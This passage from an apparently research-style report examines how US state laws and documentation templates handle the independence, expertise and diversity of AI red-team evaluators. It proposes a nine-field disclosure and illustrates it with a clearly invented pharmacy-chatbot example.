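| California AB 1405 | Not mentioned in the official digest | Required | State publishes details that auditors supply | Auditors, from 2029 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Applicants describe staff qualifications | Applicants submit policies | Application and annual report to a state department | Only participants in a voluntary pilot |

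Illinois has the strongest rule for developers because it requires independent audits of those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits of leading developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

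A May 2026 version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), gives more detail, though the enacted wording may differ. It required the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of leading models. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The audit report had to list the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

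That would be more information about evaluators than almost any of the 20 reports in the audit cards survey contained. However, the developer could redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The bill also did not define "financial interest". The term would clearly cover owning shares in a developer, but it is less clear whether it would cover a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic.

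The first of two California laws that work together, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognizing expert evaluators. The agency must consider whether an organisation has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. Recognized evaluators must report relevant funding changes every year, but the law states that developers do not have to hire one.

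The other law requires anyone who carries out the audits it covers to register. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must refuse a job if a "financial, business, employment, or other interest" could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This wording is broader than the Illinois bill's and would more plausibly cover a commercial partnership. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions can be exempt from some of the independence rules.

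Legislators weakened one protection before passing AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. They can seek one once the audit ends, although the general rule on conflicts might still apply. Brundage and colleagues want both waiting periods and compulsory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships.

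SB 813 and the May version of the Illinois bill both let developers pay their evaluators but forbid payment that depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to pass a model, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired again, because the developer chooses its evaluator. A pooled fund would take that choice away from the developer.

Connecticut's law creates a pilot programme, running from October 2027 to March 2031, for up to five evaluators. Under section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), applicants must describe their staff's qualifications and submit policies "to avoid conflicts of interest". They must also say which harms they will check for and propose an acceptable level for each risk, so they do part of the commissioner's work, although the state decides whom to approve. If the approved evaluators all come from a similar professional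 background, they may propose similar lists of harms and leave out the same ones.

Who writes the criteria matters for the same reason. California's agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may also consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations, but the law does not require it to. The people most likely to raise everyday harms such as unfair hiring are therefore not guaranteed a place in the working groups.

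### Diversity and the evaluators the laws leave out

SB 813, Connecticut's section on the pilot and the May version of the Illinois bill do not require evaluators to have varied backgrounds. The Connecticut act does, however, require officials to use "best efforts" to reflect the state's "racial, gender and geographic diversity" on a council that oversees fairness in the cannabis industry.

A general law on AI evaluators could reasonably leave out diversity. An official can check whether an auditor owns shares in a developer, but the differences that matter among evaluators depend on the risk. A quota for age and sex would not put a Spanish speaker on the pharmacy company's team, and it could make a uniform team of engineers look diverse.

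A rule for a particular kind of harm could be more precise. Kalkar and colleagues describe an accessibility testing framework that calls for red teams to include accessibility experts, disability rights advocates and people with disabilities. A legislator could require this for systems that disabled people depend on without defining diversity for every AI test.

Federal proposals have so far followed the states in focusing on evaluators' competence and independence. According to Kalkar and colleagues' list of American measures, the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to have licensed evaluators assess them every six months. Like the Illinois law, it concerns catastrophic risks. Congress had not passed it as of October 2026.

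Even the strictest of these rules would not cover most red-teamers. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. The audit does not test the model from scratch, and the personnel listed are the auditors. The audit report may never describe the attackers and raters who produced the developer's safety findings, who may be employees or crowdworkers. The May version of the bill also required a developer releasing a model to summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but a company could do that without describing the evaluators' expertise, languages or conflicts of interest.

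The pharmacy company would face even fewer requirements. The Illinois audit rule would not apply because the company did not train a leading model and earns far less than $500 million. It could have twelve English-speaking engineers test its chatbot, then announce that the chatbot is safe without saying who tested it.

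## How to report who the evaluators were

Several templates exist for describing the people behind an AI evaluation or a dataset. Their designers had different purposes, and none includes every question a reader of a red-team report would want answered.

### Five existing templates

Staufer and colleagues found that reports seldom give evaluators' backgrounds or conflicts of interest, and designed audit cards to fill such gaps. Their checklist suits any kind of AI evaluation, including red-teaming, and a developer can add the answers to an existing report. It is the most thorough of the five on money and control, with questions about whether anyone independent helped choose the evaluators, whether the company has paid them before, whether they earn more for finding faults, and what their contracts forbid them to disclose.

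A data statement describes a collection of text, speech or signing. The current version, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, has 17 elements. One covers the demographics of the people whose language is in the dataset, and another covers the demographics of the annotators. In a set of red-team conversations, these two groups would be the attackers and the raters. The header also gives the names and affiliations of the dataset's curators, who have some of a commissioner's powers. No element is devoted to how the curators recruited people or divided the work.

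*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists 25 questions for researchers who pay crowdworkers to label data. Two concern which perspectives the researchers favoured and which they screened out. In a hypothetical example, a team that wants tweets rated for toxicity looks for people who have experienced online harassment, then rejects applicants who do not label several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. A reader who saw only the ratings might attribute a high toxicity rate to the tweets alone, when part of it could come from how the team selected raters.

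The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a form for experiments in which people judge a computer's output, usually text. The third version, *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024), has separate questions on whether the evaluators are experts, were paid, or already knew the researchers, and whether any of the researchers took part. An earlier version had a single broad question about the type of evaluator. Belz and Thomson (2025) explain in their conference paper on the new form, *HEDS 3.0*, that separate questions prompt people to consider each characteristic.

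*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for reports on whether a model has dangerous knowledge of chemistry or biology. If people graded the model's answers, the report must give their qualifications and affiliations. For full marks, it must also give the number of graders and describe how the developer recruited them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting the standard is not sufficient for red-teaming.

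Most of a data statement describes the dataset, so the table compares only the other four templates. "Partly" means a question touches on the matter without covering it.

| Detail | Audit cards | CrowdWorkSheets | Human Evaluation Datasheet | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of evaluators | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recruitment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People who declined or were removed | No | Partly | Partly | No |
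| Evaluators' languages | No | No | Partly | No |
| Expertise | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Demographics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conflicts of interest | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Limits on publication | Yes | No | No | No |
| Convictions | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| AI models as raters | No | No | No | Yes |
| Each person's share of the work | Partly | No | No | No |
| Harms that nobody was equipped to judge | Partly | Partly | No | No |

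### A minimum disclosure

A company could combine the most useful questions in nine fields, each of which lets readers draw a conclusion they otherwise could not.

| Field | What to report | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and numbers | How many evaluators attacked, rated and arbitrated, who set the scope, and who had more than one role | Whether anyone independent of the attackers and the company judged the results |
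| Recruitment, selection and refusals | Where the company looked, how it chose, and how many people declined, left or were removed | Whether the selection favoured people likely to give a particular answer |
| Languages, regions and expertise | Separate counts for attackers and raters | Which failures somebody on the team could have recognized |
| Relevant demographics | Only characteristics connected with a harm in the test | Whether people affected by that harm took part |
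| Funding, employers and publication rights | Who paid, what other business they have together, and who could change or block the report | Which way a stake might push the results, and whether findings could be missing |
| Relevant convictions | Views on disputed cases, recorded before the test | Which verdicts might change with different raters |
| AI evaluators | Model, version, instructions, and accuracy on answers that people have checked | Which failures the model tends to miss, and whether others could repeat the test |
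| Shares of the work | Each evaluator's percentage, without names | Whether the people who made the team varied did much of the testing |
| Missing evaluators | Harms that nobody on the team was equipped to find or judge | Where a lack of findings means little |

Companies will be tempted to leave the raters they removed out of their reports. If three of ten raters call a reply dangerous and the company drops them for disagreeing with the majority, the remaining seven are unanimous. The Human Evaluation Datasheet has a question about rules for excluding people, but its instructions are to leave excluded evaluators out of the count. In the DICES study, that would have hidden 19 of the 123 raters.

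The demographic field is deliberately narrow. Kunilovskaya and colleagues took a similar approach when scoring how fully research papers described their annotators. They divided the number of details a paper reported by the number that applied to its task, counting five additional demographic details only if the task involved subjective or social judgements. A red team that looks for wrong doses has little reason to publish its members' religions, but one that tests for religious insults may have good reason to do so.

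The STREAM criteria are a good template for reporting on AI raters. They cover the underlying model and any changes to it, the instructions, the number of times the rater graded each answer, and how well its grades matched those of people or another model. A red team should describe any AI attackers in the same way, and add the personas and sample attacks those attackers started from.

The last field is the easiest to overlook because it concerns people who were not on the team. It can list only gaps that the company has noticed, so an empty entry does not prove that the team had none.

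### Evidence for the fields

A randomized experiment supports naming funders and employers, although its subjects were forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Research on drug trials gives readers reason to ask who could have blocked publication. For AI evaluators, experiments on AI models show that results can depend on which model a company uses and how it words the instructions.

The evidence shows that raters' expertise affects their judgments, but not always in the expected direction. Díaz and colleagues cite a study of tweeted images connected with gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which annotators with ties to the community interpreted the images differently from social work graduate students trained for the task. In other research they cite, medical experts were more likely than non-experts to think a text stated a medical fact when it did not, because they already knew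 the fact was true. Readers therefore need to know what expertise the raters had, and cannot assume that more is better. The evidence on languages is only suggestive, because Singapore's challenge had no comparison team.

Demographic groups of raters can disagree sharply about particular outputs, but group membership usually explains little of the overall variation in ratings. This supports reporting a characteristic when it is relevant to the harm being tested, but not reporting a standard list for every test. The case for reporting evaluators' convictions is weaker, since researchers' politics shifted their average results in one study but predicted any one team's answer poorly.

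Other fields are justified mainly by argument. Arithmetic shows that an uneven division of work can cancel the benefit of a mixed team, and the division was very uneven on Anthropic's early red team, but nobody there measured how many failures the team missed as a result. Removing dissenters must raise agreement, but we can't infer from this how often companies do it. The argument for listing missing evaluators is that people rarely find failures that nobody on their team would recognize.

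The templates have had only limited testing. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe revising an earlier version of their template by working with practitioners and comparing it with another toolkit. McCaslin and colleagues asked five people to score two reports with a draft of STREAM, then clarified the wording. Such checks can show that people can use a template, but not that readers draw better conclusions from the answers. Experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that readers often fail to correct for conflicts they are told about, so a company should state in its own report how the facts it discloses limit its conclusions.

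### A completed example

Everything in this example is invented. A company that made a pharmacy chatbot announces: "Twelve evaluators tested our chatbot in 2,000 conversations. They found 22 failures, all of them wrong doses in English. We have fixed them, and the chatbot is safe for patients." It publishes this disclosure with the announcement.

| Field | Invented disclosure |
|---|---|
| Roles and numbers | Eleven people and one AI model took part: seven attackers, three human raters, one AI rater and one arbitrator. Nobody had two roles. The company set the scope. |
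| Recruitment, selection and refusals | The company and a testing firm invited 15 people they already knew. Three declined, two of them because the contract would not let them publish. One attacker left after two days, and the 2,000 conversations do not include that person's 40. |
| Languages, regions and expertise | All 11 people live in the United States and speak English. The attackers were three pharmacists, two security engineers, a crisis counsellor and a nurse. The nurse, who worked in Spanish, was the only Spanish speaker. The raters were two pharmacists and a doctor, and the arbitrator was a pharmacist. |
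| Relevant demographics | All 11 people have health insurance. In an anonymous survey, between zero and two said they had been through a suicidal crisis. The company collected no other demographic information. |
| Funding, employers and publication rights | The company paid the firm a fixed fee, and the firm has bid for a second contract. The two engineers and the arbitrator are company employees. The company could remove trade secrets from the report but removed nothing. |
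| Relevant convictions | Before the test, all three human raters said that a chatbot should tell carers how many sleeping tablets are dangerous. They agreed to let the company publish this. |
| AI evaluators | The AI rater was the March version of a model called Example-4, with the instructions in an appendix. It screened every conversation and passed 300 to the human raters. In a check on English replies, it missed 4 of 40 dangerous ones. |
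| Shares of the work | The pharmacists made 35%, 30% and 10% of the attacks, the engineers 9% and 8%, the nurse 5% and the counsellor 3%. Two human raters read each of the 300 conversations. They agreed on 13 failures and disagreed about 40 other conversations. The arbitrator counted nine of those as failures. |
| Missing evaluators | Nobody had rationed medicine because of its cost. None of the human raters could read Spanish, so they used machine translation. |

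Pharmacists made 75% of the attacks, so the effective number of professions among the attackers is only 1.7, although the list shows four. The team was less varied than the announcement implies. The test is therefore more informative about doses, and less informative about everything else, than the announcement suggests.

The crisis counsellor had only 60 conversations, none of which produced a recorded failure. To see how little this proves, a reader can find the failure rate r at which a run of n conversations without a failure would still happen 5% of the time:

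(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For the counsellor's 60 conversations, r is 4.9%. If the chatbot gave a dangerous answer to about one in 20 people in distress, the counsellor would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing. For the nurse's 100 conversations in Spanish, r is 3.0%. If the pharmacists had found nothing in their 1,500 conversations, r would have been 0.2%. These figures are rough, because attackers do not choose questions at random and raters can miss failures.

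The human raters never saw 1,700 of the conversations. If the AI rater misses 10% of wrong doses, as it did in the check, the test probably produced about two more wrong doses than the 22 recorded. Nobody checked the AI rater on Spanish replies, so the lack of Spanish failures is even weaker evidence than the nurse's small share of the work suggests.

A company employee settled all 40 disagreements and dismissed 31 of them, which left a total of 22. A different arbitrator could have reached any total from 13 to 53. This doesn't prove that the employee was wrong, but readers should treat 22 as the company's own count. Similarly, anyone who thinks a chatbot should never say how many sleeping tablets are dangerous would need to reread those replies, because all the human raters held the opposite view.

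The reader could then draw a narrower conclusion than the company's. A team of mostly pharmacists found at least 13 wrong doses in English, which the company says it has fixed. The test provides weak evidence about how the chatbot treats people in distress, very little about Spanish, and almost none about patients who ration medicine. It also does not show that the fixes worked, because nobody retested the chatbot.

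### Protecting people on a small team

Leaving out names may not hide anyone in a small team. Kunilovskaya and colleagues describe their 12 annotators as two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students and two master's students. Some of them also co-wrote the paper, so a reader could probably identify several of them. That is harmless when the only other information is that they read English well, but it could be harmful if the paper had also reported the professors' health.

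The invented company reduces this risk by reporting the number of people who had been through a suicidal crisis as a range of zero to two, and by not linking the answers to people's professions. It also has to avoid publishing other numbers that let readers work out the exact figure. If it stated elsewhere that ten people had never been through a crisis, anyone could subtract ten from 11 and learn that one person had. Unanimous answers also reveal what each person said, so the company needed the raters' permission to publish that all three said yes.

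Such precautions make the disclosure less useful, because a reader who sees "zero to two" cannot tell whether anyone on the team had been through a crisis. Interviewees in Staufer and colleagues' study could choose how much to reveal, and three of the ten withheld the kind of organisation they worked for. A red team could offer its members the same choice, but it should report how many withheld something.

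The company could also put the details in a restricted annex. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when information is too dangerous to publish, developers share it with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms in the public report that it has seen it. The same method could work for evaluators' personal information if they agree and the law allows it. An independent body could also match survey answers to individual attacks and publish only the totals.

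### Sensitive information and stigma

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from processing information that reveals a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, which is hard to show when an employer questions its own staff. Belz and Thomson include questions on how researchers have handled such information, on ethics approval and on impact assessments.

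The simplest remedy is to collect less information. Asking evaluators whether a chatbot should state a lethal dose is more useful than asking about political parties, and less likely to reveal a protected belief. McMillan-Major and Bender advise researchers to decide at the start what they will collect, to leave time for ethical review and to consult communities early about suitable categories. They also advise stating explicitly when information is unavailable. A company that could not lawfully ask about ethnicity can say so, so that readers don't take the missing data as a sign of diversity.

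Even a lawful question can pressure people, especially those who need the work. Díaz and colleagues warn of "predatory inclusion", in which an organisation brings marginalized people into a project on terms that exploit them. They also ask whether annotators knew the risks beforehand and whether they can later withdraw their data.

A company can make questions about evaluators' backgrounds optional, pay people whether or not they answer, and have someone outside the company collect the answers. It can also recruit through a patients' organisation, which could confirm that everyone it sent has relevant experience without telling the company anything more. The company must then leave the evaluators' names out of the report, because naming someone on a panel of people who have had eating disorders, for example, would reveal that person's diagnosis.

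### False and empty declarations

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to verify what evaluators disclose. Some fields are much easier to check than others. For a sample of reports, an auditor could use contracts to check who paid and who could block publication, the testing software's logs to check how much each person did, and a short test to check whether someone reads Spanish. Nobody can confirm a declared belief in this way, so it deserves less weight unless the rater's verdicts on known cases support it.

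Staufer and colleagues point out that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. A specific declaration helps with this even if nobody checks it at the time. A single old contract can disprove a company's statement that no evaluator had worked for it before, whereas a claim that its evaluators were "independent experts" is much harder to disprove.

A company can also answer every question truthfully but reveal almost nothing. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones, such as whether a report describes the question-writers' experience in the subject. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend that someone outside the project interview a member of the team, turning each part of the template into a question. An outsider is more likely to notice that "medical experts" could mean three pharmacists and no counsellor.

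Because companies fill in these forms themselves, outsiders should score the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did this with STREAM for three reports on leading models. Scoring need not be prohibitively expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €6,300 of staff time, or roughly €150 per paper, to have people code how 41 papers described their annotators, with at least two readers for each paper. But a score that counts every field equally can mislead, because a report that omits only the evaluators' financial ties still gets eight out of nine.

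### Cost to small evaluators

Detailed forms take time, and small organisations have the least to spare. Shimorina and Belz (2022) say that completing an earlier version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet takes substantial effort. Belz and Thomson say that the effort falls considerably with practice, and they provide software that turns the answers into an appendix. McCaslin and colleagues say that many of the STREAM criteria need only a few sentences, but Staufer and colleagues expect thorough reporting to be a burden on small evaluators and on tests with tight deadlines.

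The nine fields should take less time to complete than most of these forms because much of the information already exists. A testing firm can write one statement about its funding and update it for each report, and its software can calculate each person's share of the work. If the firm drafts the disclosure before the test begins, it may notice a gap, such as having nobody who can rate replies in Spanish, while there is still time to hire someone. The commissioner should pay for the hours this takes, since a small firm on a fixed fee would otherwise have to take them out of its testing time.
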